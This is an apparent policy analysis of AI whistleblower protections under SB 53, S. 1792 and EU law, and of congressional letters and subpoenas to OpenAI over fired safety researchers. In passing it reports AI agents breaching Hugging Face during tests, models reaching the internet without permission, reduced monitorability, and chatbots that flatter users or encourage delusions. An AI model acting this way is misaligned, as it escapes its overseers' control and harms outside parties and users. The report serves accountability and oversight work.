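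In California, a large lab that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law, which closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. That is unlikely to deter OpenAI, but the law protects whistleblowers who report a violation even when the penalty is small.

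*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. This is true of reports of danger, but the paper leaves out that SB 53 also protects reports of violations, whatever the level of risk. For example, to be protected, an employee who reports that the lab published a false summary of its tests doesn't have to show that the model could kill anyone.

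### Where a report goes and what happens next

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside groups such as METR, or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't get to see it.

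The anonymous channel might have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. The executives turned them down, and the directors may never have heard about the warning. If the two employees were covered and their concern met the legal definition, a report through the channel would have had to reach the directors within about three months. That is slow when a company is hurrying to release a model, but the requirement makes it harder for managers to keep a complaint from the directors.

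An employee can use the channel on a "good faith" belief, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone who is sincere but badly mistaken could therefore file a proper anonymous report and have no protection if the company identified them.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent protected disclosures. They must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice or by sending one each year. OpenAI's old exit agreements worked partly because employees didn't know the terms until they left, so a yearly notice is useful. But a lab can still ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it publicly, because SB 53 doesn't protect public criticism.

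In court, SB 53 follows California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to justify the punishment. A judge with reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred can grant a quick injunction, which stays in force during an appeal. The judge must consider whether the company's action would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. For a researcher whose visa depends on the job, an order that stops a dismissal within weeks could help more than damages two years later.

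An employee who wins a lawsuit can also recover legal fees. SB 53 doesn't specify an amount for damages, but its remedies add to those in other state laws.

The public doesn't yet know how many people have used these laws. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General's first annual summary for the legislature isn't due until 2027.

### Who is left out

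Jacob Coxon did pretraining research, so he probably wouldn't have been a covered employee under SB 53 at OpenAI or Anthropic. An engineer who assembles training data probably isn't one either. The law doesn't mention former employees, and its definition doesn't include the independent contractors labs hire to attack their models to find weaknesses.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with giving employees a secure channel, protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights, but thinks it falls short.

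SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5, including for employees outside the covered group who report violations of SB 53 itself, so "illusion" is too strong. A pretraining researcher who discovers that the lab has broken its published framework can report this to a manager or a government agency with the same protection as someone who reports tax fraud. The narrow definition of a covered employee does harm when the danger is catastrophic but the lab has broken no rule, because the law then protects the safety team but not the pretraining researcher.

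Complaints about copyright don't qualify under SB 53's whistleblower rules, because copying books isn't on the list of catastrophic acts and SB 53 puts no duties on labs about where their data comes from. The data engineer who finds pirated books in the training set still has to rely on section 1102.5. Another California law, AB 2013, does require developers to publish documentation about their training data. If the lab's documentation left out something the law required, the engineer could report that as a second violation under section 1102.5.

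Ordinary harms mostly fall outside SB 53 too. A chatbot that encourages delusions in thousands of people may do a great deal of damage, but the harm is spread over many conversations, and the law's definition requires a single incident. SB 53 also wouldn't cover Zoë Hitzig's worry about advertising based on ChatGPT conversations, or the complaints of bias in Grok that led to the lawsuit against xAI.

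Whether SB 53 would have protected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, depends partly on their jobs, what they complained about and whom they told. Korbak and Balesni have a good argument that they were covered employees, because they worked on monitoring models' reasoning, which is closely related to the kind of deception that SB 53 lists as a critical safety incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, and whether she was covered depends on duties that OpenAI hasn't made public. It is harder to tell whether the complaints were about a protected topic. Korbak's complaint that METR would get too little access would qualify if OpenAI had promised more in its published framework, or if he reasonably thought that the restrictions hid a catastrophic danger. Balesni's proposal to keep models' reasoning readable seems more like a recommendation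 for the whole industry, unless he tied it to a specific danger in a specific model. Their complaints to managers went to permitted recipients, but messages to Ryan Greenblatt on Signal did not. To settle these questions, we would need the text of the complaints, the three job descriptions, and evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew when they decided to dismiss the three. If one of the internal complaints did qualify and contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired that person for the outside contacts or the email access alone.

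### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. His original co-sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Elissa Slotkin, another Democrat, joined later, according to BillTrack50. A companion House bill, H.R. 3460, contains the same ban on retaliation.

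S. 1792 would protect people who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be any breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure is legal. The bill doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Employees must "reasonably" believe that what they report is a violation or a vulnerability. This is a bit stricter than Luskin's summary in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which says they need only act in good faith.

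The bill would also cover the data engineer, because copyright law is federal. It would protect a report about pirated books nationwide, including in states with weaker laws than California's.

The federal bill defines a security vulnerability as any lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI board members about foreign spies fits that definition almost exactly. Under SB 53 he would have had to connect the theft to a catastrophe or to a breach of OpenAI's framework. Under the federal bill he would only have needed a reasonable belief that the security was inadequate. He might still have had to argue that board members were covered recipients, because the bill protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" with authority to act, and it isn't obvious that an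 outside director works for the company.

Employees could report outside the company to the US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, or any member or committee of Congress. The list, like California's, does not include the press or independent researchers.

The bill covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* notes that AI companies rely heavily on contract workers for training and safety testing. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could be very important at a lab. A lab that stopped a former researcher from selling vested shares because the researcher had written to a senator might well be breaking this rule. The bill wouldn't have helped Coxon, because he made his criticism public.

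An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Complaints go first to the Department of Labor, and if it hasn't decided within 180 days, the employee can ask for a jury trial in federal court. The six-year time limit that Legal 500 describes applies to the court case. For the complaint to the Department, the bill borrows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law that gives people 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies this, an employee who waits a year could be too late to file one.

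No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill as an answer to labs' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, but it is only a partial one. An employee who had signed OpenAI's old exit papers could still report a danger to Congress and sue over any retaliation. But unlike SB 53, which forbids agreements that block protected reports, the bill wouldn't stop companies from using such papers, and it wouldn't require them to tell employees about their rights. A departing employee who reads a frightening contract without consulting a lawyer may never learn that part of it is unenforceable.

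### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 still listed this as the latest action a year later. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

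Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical terms in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, though S. 1792 already did that. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members were still negotiating the contents of the final bill in early December, and that there was a push to add restrictions on chip exports. A proposed amendment doesn't automatically become part of the final text, so the whistleblower terms could easily be dropped.

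In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues say the draft includes whistleblower protections, but they consider Grassley's stronger. Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft, and its safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

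This package could reduce what whistleblowers in California are protected for reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control and override AB 2013. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress removed the duty to follow a published framework, breaking the framework would no longer be a violation, and employees would lose the most useful thing SB 53 gave them to report. They would be no worse off if Congress replaced that duty with an equally specific one, because section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

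Senate negotiators were considering a similar trade, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would override state AI laws, but also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A legal duty of care could help whistleblowers a lot even if the bill never mentioned them, because employees who reported carelessness about safety would then be reporting illegal conduct.

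### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. New York also has an unusually broad general whistleblower statute. According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws generally protect only reports of legal violations, but New York is an exception. A tester there may therefore have a claim based on danger alone, even without working on a safety team or predicting a billion dollars of damage.

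The European Union's AI Act instead builds on a general Whistleblower Directive adopted in 2019, as Bommasani and colleagues note. People can report infringements of the AI Act under the directive and complain to the national authorities that supervise the market. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, also opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches.

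The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or if the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the fourth principle of "A Right to Warn", which American labs have been reluctant to accept and which neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 contains. But member states apply the directive through their own employment law, so it mostly helps people who work in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but probably can't rely on a European court for protection against being fired.

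### The tester who saw the tests cut short

Under general law, the tester whose managers stopped a series of safety tests halfway had little protection unless the lab had misled somebody. The table shows what SB 53 has changed since January 2026 and what S. 1792 would add.

| Whom the tester tells | SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | Protected if the lab's framework required the tests, if the lab misdescribed them, or if there is a catastrophic danger | Protected if the lab failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or broke federal law |
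| A regulator | The same, for reports to the state Attorney General or a federal authority | The same, for reports to any regulator or law enforcement agency |
| Congress | Unclear, because SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority" | Protected, for reports to any member or committee |
| A newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

The tester's position in California now depends heavily on how the lab wrote its framework. If the lab committed to finishing a particular set of tests for biological weapons before every release, stopping halfway is a violation. If it committed only to "appropriate" testing, managers can argue that half was appropriate. SB 53 therefore gives labs a reason to promise less. Labs can also change a framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, so cutting short a test for racial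 bias or bad medical advice probably wouldn't breach it.

S. 1792 doesn't depend on the lab's promises, but a lab can avoid creating the evidence an employee would need by skipping a test. If the first half of the tests showed that the model could help to make a weapon, the tester can point to a specific danger that managers ignored. But if they showed nothing, the danger is that nobody knows what the second half would have found. A court might accept that launching a partly tested model is a failure to respond to a danger, or it might decide that the tester was only guessing.

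In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, so abandoning the evaluation could itself be an infringement. The tester may therefore not need to prove a danger.

### Objections to these laws

Employers can reasonably complain that "substantial and specific danger" is vague. Researchers at the same lab often disagree about whether a model is safe, and a manager who overrules one of them shouldn't automatically face a lawsuit. S. 1792 also reaches far beyond frontier labs, because it defines AI broadly and applies to almost any employer. It excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors, but it could easily cover a hospital or a bank.

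Sayidali and colleagues reply that the standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak. That is a good answer to the claim that judges can't apply the standard, but it is less convincing about how predictable their rulings would be. A judge in a case about an unsafe aircraft or a contaminated drug can consult established safety standards, and AI has few of those. The bill would give the tester no new protection for simply disagreeing with a manager. It requires a particular danger and a reasonable belief, and it doesn't oblige the company to follow the employee's advice.

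Labs also worry that employees' reports could expose secrets. A report about a dangerous model may describe how the model works or how to get around its safeguards, and S. 1792 would let employees send it to any of the 535 members of Congress. SB 53 handles this risk better because it keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires state officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing them on. S. 1792 has no equivalent rule.

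The secrecy problem could also hurt whistleblowers. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", and the existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. A tester might send a senator technical details about a danger that is legal. The bill calls a lab's failure to respond to such a danger an "AI violation", but it doesn't make the failure illegal. The lab could therefore argue that the immunity doesn't apply, that revealing the secret was unlawful, and that the bill gives the tester no protection. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to everything the bill allows people to report.

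The bill would do less than some supporters expect. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025) that it "ensures" fear of retaliation doesn't silence employees, which no statute can do. Sayidali and colleagues discuss the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in early 2026 after opposing a product launch, and observe that almost nobody can prove this was retaliation. Making the company prove its reasons would help someone in her position, but only after she had found a lawyer, shown that her report contributed to the dismissal, and probably spent years on the case.

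Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers a reward, unlike the SEC's program, which pays successful whistleblowers a share of large penalties. That program would be hard to copy in California while the maximum penalty is $1 million, since even 30% of that is far less than many lab employees have in equity. Legal 500 suggests the False Claims Act as another possibility. It lets people sue on the government's behalf when the government has been defrauded, and keep part of what they recover. An employee might be able to use it if a lab had lied about its tests to sell a model to a federal agency.

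## What has Congress demanded of OpenAI, and was there a Senate subpoena?

Members of Congress have questioned OpenAI about its treatment of employees since the summer of 2024, mostly by letter. Because a company can legally decline to answer such letters, OpenAI largely decided how much Congress learned. Searches have found no Senate subpoena on the subject, in January 2025 or since.

### Three letters in the summer of 2024

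On 22 July 2024, nine days after the Washington Post reported that the whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, five senators wrote to Sam Altman. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, signed first, followed by Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King. They asked 12 questions, four of them about employees (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

The senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI wouldn't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff. They also asked whether the company would remove any other terms it could use to punish public criticism, such as its power to stop people from selling their equity in tender offers. The second question mattered because OpenAI had promised in May not to cancel anyone's vested equity but hadn't given up its power to block sales.

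The senators also asked how staff could raise concerns about safety and cybersecurity, and whether anyone had complained about the company's cybersecurity. In the last of the four questions, they noted that OpenAI requires its suppliers to ban retaliation and give workers a way to report problems, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules itself.

Chuck Grassley's letter of 1 August was narrower and harder to answer with a general statement. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements and, if so, for copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities since the start of 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted each request. His last request was for the number, basis and outcome of any SEC investigations over the same period.

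The question about permission addressed the whistleblowers' allegation that staff needed OpenAI's consent before talking to the government. The number of requests would have been hard to interpret, because zero could mean that nobody had anything to report or that nobody wanted to tell the company they were considering a report. Grassley also asked for all records of each request, which could have revealed to his office who had made it.

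A week later Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Representative Lori Trahan sent the most detailed of the three letters. They asked how many reports OpenAI's anonymous hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what happened in each case, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who had made one. They requested every version of the employee handbook since January 2022. They also asked for an account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto.

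Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI's staff appeared to have raised their safety concerns publicly only after a product's release. If so, the warnings reached the public too late to influence that release. The lawmakers' questions about the hotline and the veto were a way to find out whether anyone inside the company had heard the concerns sooner.

### What OpenAI answered

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the five senators on 31 July, almost two weeks before their deadline. He wrote that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage", according to NDTV, and that employees had ways to raise concerns about safety. He also repeated OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety.

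The more specific parts of Kwon's reply appear in the questions Warren and Trahan asked about it. He told the senators that OpenAI had opened its "Integrity Line" in March 2024. He described a handbook that banned retaliation and stated that employees could report to any national, federal, state or local government agency. He also wrote that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees, told them so in May, and sent a further message in July.

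That last statement went further than OpenAI's May memo, which made an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The July message may have removed the exception, or Kwon may have described the release too broadly. Warren and Trahan asked for copies of both messages, which would have shown which explanation was right.

In a letter that Senator Warren's office published, she and Representative Trahan also asked OpenAI which document would govern if the handbook told employees they could go to any agency but an agreement they had signed required the company's consent first. An employee who had to guess might well stay silent, even if a court would have refused to enforce the agreement.

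Kwon had given the senators a list of policies, but a policy doesn't show how a company treats the people who use it. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports had reached the board and how many employees had been disciplined afterwards. Those numbers would have been more informative, although even complete figures would leave out people who were too nervous to call.

Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 July and again on 29 July, before he sent his letter. OpenAI responded publicly to the letter, but his staff said it hadn't provided the records, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Democrats then controlled the Senate, and Grassley was the senior Republican on its Budget Committee, so he couldn't issue a subpoena himself.

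### Former staff testify

On 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from four witnesses. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had voted to remove Altman in 2023; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

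Saunders had signed "A Right to Warn", the June open letter. NBC DFW's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risk'* quotes the letter's complaint that AI companies have "only weak obligations" to share what they know with governments. A hearing is one way around this, since a former employee can give senators information that the company hasn't shared.

He testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's security to steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His other main point was much less specific. He said he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about highly capable AI. OpenAI's access records could confirm or refute the security claim, which also agrees with what Leopold Aschenbrenner had told board members, though Aschenbrenner was mostly worried about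 foreign spies.

Saunders risked prosecution if he lied, but no current OpenAI executive was there to answer him, and he brought no internal records. The subcommittee could have asked the company for those records and, if necessary, tried to subpoena them. Senators would then have known whether the weaknesses were as serious as he described and when management learned of them.

### Did the Senate subpoena OpenAI in January 2025?

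Web searches turn up no evidence of a Senate subpoena in January 2025 about OpenAI's treatment of employees who raise concerns. Committees sometimes issue subpoenas without announcing them, so only their own records could rule one out. But without such a record or a reliable news report, there is no good reason to believe one was issued.

The press would probably have noticed a Senate subpoena about whistleblowers at OpenAI, because the death of Suchir Balaji, a former employee, had become national news only weeks before. In November 2025, reporters covered a House subpoena of OpenAI about a much drier subject the day it was issued.

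That month, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, publicly called for an investigation of Balaji's death. He spoke as one member of the House and didn't order OpenAI to produce anything. His appeal concerned how Balaji died, not how the company treated employees who complained.

A Senate subpoena was possible. Republicans had just won control of the Senate, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025), published on 22 January, notes that Republican chairs would set the investigative agenda in both chambers. Grassley became chairman of the Judiciary Committee that month, which put him in a far better position to demand the documents OpenAI had withheld. The step he is known to have taken was introducing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May.

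### How a Senate subpoena works

The Senate's rules let its committees and subcommittees demand documents and testimony. Each committee decides who has to approve a subpoena. The chair often needs the agreement of the other party's senior member or, failing that, a majority vote of the committee. A senator in the minority can't issue one alone, and neither can a group of senators writing in their own names, as Schatz and his colleagues did.

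A congressional inquiry must concern a subject on which Congress could pass a law. That would be easy to show for OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers, since a bill about it is already before the Senate. Trade secrecy isn't by itself a valid reason to refuse a subpoena, although committees often agree to view sensitive documents in private.

A subpoena can also help an employee who wants to talk. An NDA can't lawfully excuse a witness from a congressional order to testify, so committees sometimes subpoena people who are willing to appear. A researcher in Saunders's position could then answer questions about confidential matters with much less fear of a lawsuit from a former employer.

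If the recipient refuses, the committee can't impose a punishment itself. It has to ask the full Senate to vote, usually for one of these:

- **Civil enforcement.** The Senate's lawyers ask a federal court in Washington to order compliance. Someone who disobeys the court can face fines or jail until they comply.
- **Criminal contempt.** The Senate refers the case to the Justice Department, which can prosecute. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, but a conviction punishes the refusal and doesn't necessarily produce the documents.

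The Senate can in theory also have its own officers detain a witness, but it hasn't done so since the 1930s.

Enforcing a subpoena can take months, even when the Senate wins in court. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website, over its handling of adverts for sex trafficking. He refused to hand over documents. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena. OpenAI released several models in less time than that in 2026, so a subpoena would be more useful for finding out what went wrong than for stopping a launch.

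### Subpoenas that OpenAI did receive

Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, issued the House subpoena of November 2025, demanding OpenAI's communications with foreign governments about content moderation. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that he was concerned that rules against disinformation and harmful content in the European Union, the UK and Brazil could limit what Americans say online. MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) reports that he justified the demand partly by citing ChatGPT's status as a very large platform under EU law.

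Jordan's subpoena wasn't about employees, but he could compel an answer because he chairs the committee, while members with less power could only request answers about whistleblowers. A House subpoena lapses when a Congress ends, so the committee would need to issue a new one to keep compelling an answer after January 2027.

On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, served a much broader subpoena on OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* reports that the coalition wanted documents on subjects including advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, its handling of health data and its safety policies. The coalition was also investigating how ChatGPT treats children and whether it flatters users.

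A congressional committee investigates to write or improve laws, and can't fine a company for what it finds. Attorneys general enforce existing laws, usually consumer protection laws, and can sue. They can also go to court over an unanswered subpoena without a Senate vote. Their request about safety policies might turn up written warnings from employees, even though the coalition wasn't investigating retaliation.

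A subpoena is worded as an order, unlike a letter of inquiry. The five senators wrote that they "request the following information". When the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI that August about the Hugging Face breach, the subpoena began "YOU ARE ORDERED TO APPEAR", cited the state law that authorised it, and defined OpenAI to include its employees and board members. The warnings that two employees sent executives before the breach would be natural evidence in a case about it.

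The Federal Trade Commission then ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in October to produce documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the agency could compel the companies to testify before Congress. That seems to be a mistake, since the commission can take testimony for its own investigation but cannot summon witnesses for Congress.

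### Hawley, Blumenthal and the reaction to Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. The next day, Hawley wrote to Altman that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI" and cited three Anthropic researchers who had spoken out that week, as Mills reports. These were probably Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks.

Hawley said he opened the investigation because of "new, disturbing evidence" about the Hugging Face breach, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. He accused OpenAI of redacting important details and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* says he opened the investigation in light of concerns such as Coxon's. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley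 probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, says Hawley used the researchers' warnings to bolster his inquiry. That seems about right, since he was investigating the breach and the warnings gave him a reason to call the matter urgent.

Because Hawley chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that oversees disaster management, he had more power than most of the people who had written to Altman, and his letter opened a formal inquiry. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions and set a 1 October deadline for records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. News reports mention no subpoena afterwards.

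Blumenthal also wrote to Altman on 9 September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) treats the two letters as a sign of growing concern in Washington about AI escaping human control. Blumenthal (2026) asked seven questions, none of them about protecting employees, but relied on insiders throughout. He quoted an OpenAI staff member who had told Time magazine that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while", and demanded a list of those incidents.

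He also stated that OpenAI had disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. His footnote links to a post on X by Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired within the month. Nothing suggests that OpenAI fired Korbak because a senator had cited him. But the post was public, and none of the main whistleblower statutes would have protected him for writing it.

Two of Blumenthal's questions were about the same issues as the researchers' internal complaints. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see, which Korbak had complained about inside the company. He also asked how OpenAI had assessed the effect of Astra's technical changes on oversight of the model's reasoning. Mikita Balesni had been working on a proposal to keep that reasoning readable. Full answers from OpenAI would have given the Senate an official account to compare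 with the researchers' account.

Senators' letters can contain errors too, so they aren't a substitute for the documents the senators request. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had given the outside investigators data on only a single week. A week earlier, House Democrat Greg Casar had written that they could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, more than two weeks. Both thought the period was too short, but OpenAI would need to release the terms of the investigation to show who was right.

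### The House letters

The House had started asking about the breach in July. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Altman on July 31. Their tone was fairly friendly, and Ogles (2026) looked forward to "working with industry" on the security of testing environments and on making it more transparent.

On 10 August, Casar led dozens of members in writing to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the letter to Altman, published by Casar's office, they raised the possibility of negligence and complained that OpenAI hadn't released its logs of the breach. Casar also wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. According to the headline of The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, only Johnson could make the hearings happen.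 A committee chair could have too, but Republicans held all the chairs.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, and referred Casar to a conference presentation, a blog post and the outside reports on the breach. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" and listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had told any law enforcement agency about the breach. He also said that Anthropic had failed to answer most of his questions fully (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

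One item on the OpenAI list concerned reports that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. Casar said no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied those reports. Members of Congress who had asked OpenAI in August about monitoring learned of the two employees' warnings only at the end of September, from The New York Times.

OpenAI may not have broken any law by leaving them out. Lying to Congress in an investigation that a committee has authorised is a crime, but that offence doesn't clearly cover correspondence with individual members, and omitting something is harder to prosecute than stating a falsehood. Casar called the reply inadequate and wrote again.

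### The letter about the three researchers

When news of the OpenAI dismissals broke on 1 October, Casar asked "What are they hiding?" and promised to demand transparency, Common Dreams reported. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

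This was the first 2026 letter known to focus on how OpenAI treats its staff. Casar and his colleagues asked what Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight.

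The question about other dismissals could be especially valuable because the answer might include comparable cases, which outsiders lack. Those cases would help test OpenAI's statement, in the article Hindustan Times reprinted, that it fired the three for violating "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and not for speaking out.

The House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" before OpenAI had answered, and the company could reasonably object to giving 20 politicians the personnel files of people it had fired. The researchers could consent to the release of their own files, but a committee would have to review anyone else's in private.

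The promise the Democrats wanted would also need careful wording. OpenAI would probably not accept one that covered trade secrets, but if the promise excluded them, both sides would argue over what counts as a secret, as they already do in Balesni's case.

News reports mention no reply from OpenAI. Two days before Casar's letter, the senior Democrats on three House committees also wrote to Altman. According to Targeted News Service, they were Frank Pallone of Energy and Commerce, Zoe Lofgren of Science, Space and Technology, and Jamie Raskin of Judiciary.

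### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin would normally be in line to chair their committees, and Hawley will no longer chair his subcommittee.

A majority for his party won't by itself let Casar issue a subpoena. He would need a committee chair to take up his questions, and the chair might have other priorities. Committees normally start with a request. The House Oversight Committee (2026) had subpoena power under the Republicans, but when it wrote to Altman in May 2026 about possible conflicts of interest, it began by requesting OpenAI's policies. With Casar's party in the majority, OpenAI will know that an unanswered letter could lead to a subpoena.

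Enforcing that order could still be difficult. A criminal contempt case would need the cooperation of the Justice Department, which sided with OpenAI over copyright in September. The Senate could instead sue in civil court under a special statute. The House could also sue, but that statute doesn't cover it, so it would have to authorise its own lawsuit. OpenAI might comply anyway, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and so has good reason to avoid a court fight with Congress over its treatment of whistleblowers.

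The table lists the main demands and, for comparison, two of the four subpoenas on other matters. "Not known" means no answer is established either way.

| Date | Author | Instrument | Question about employees | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | Schatz and four other senators | Letter | Non-disparagement, share sales, reporting channels and retaliation | Kwon described OpenAI's policies and hotline on 31 July |
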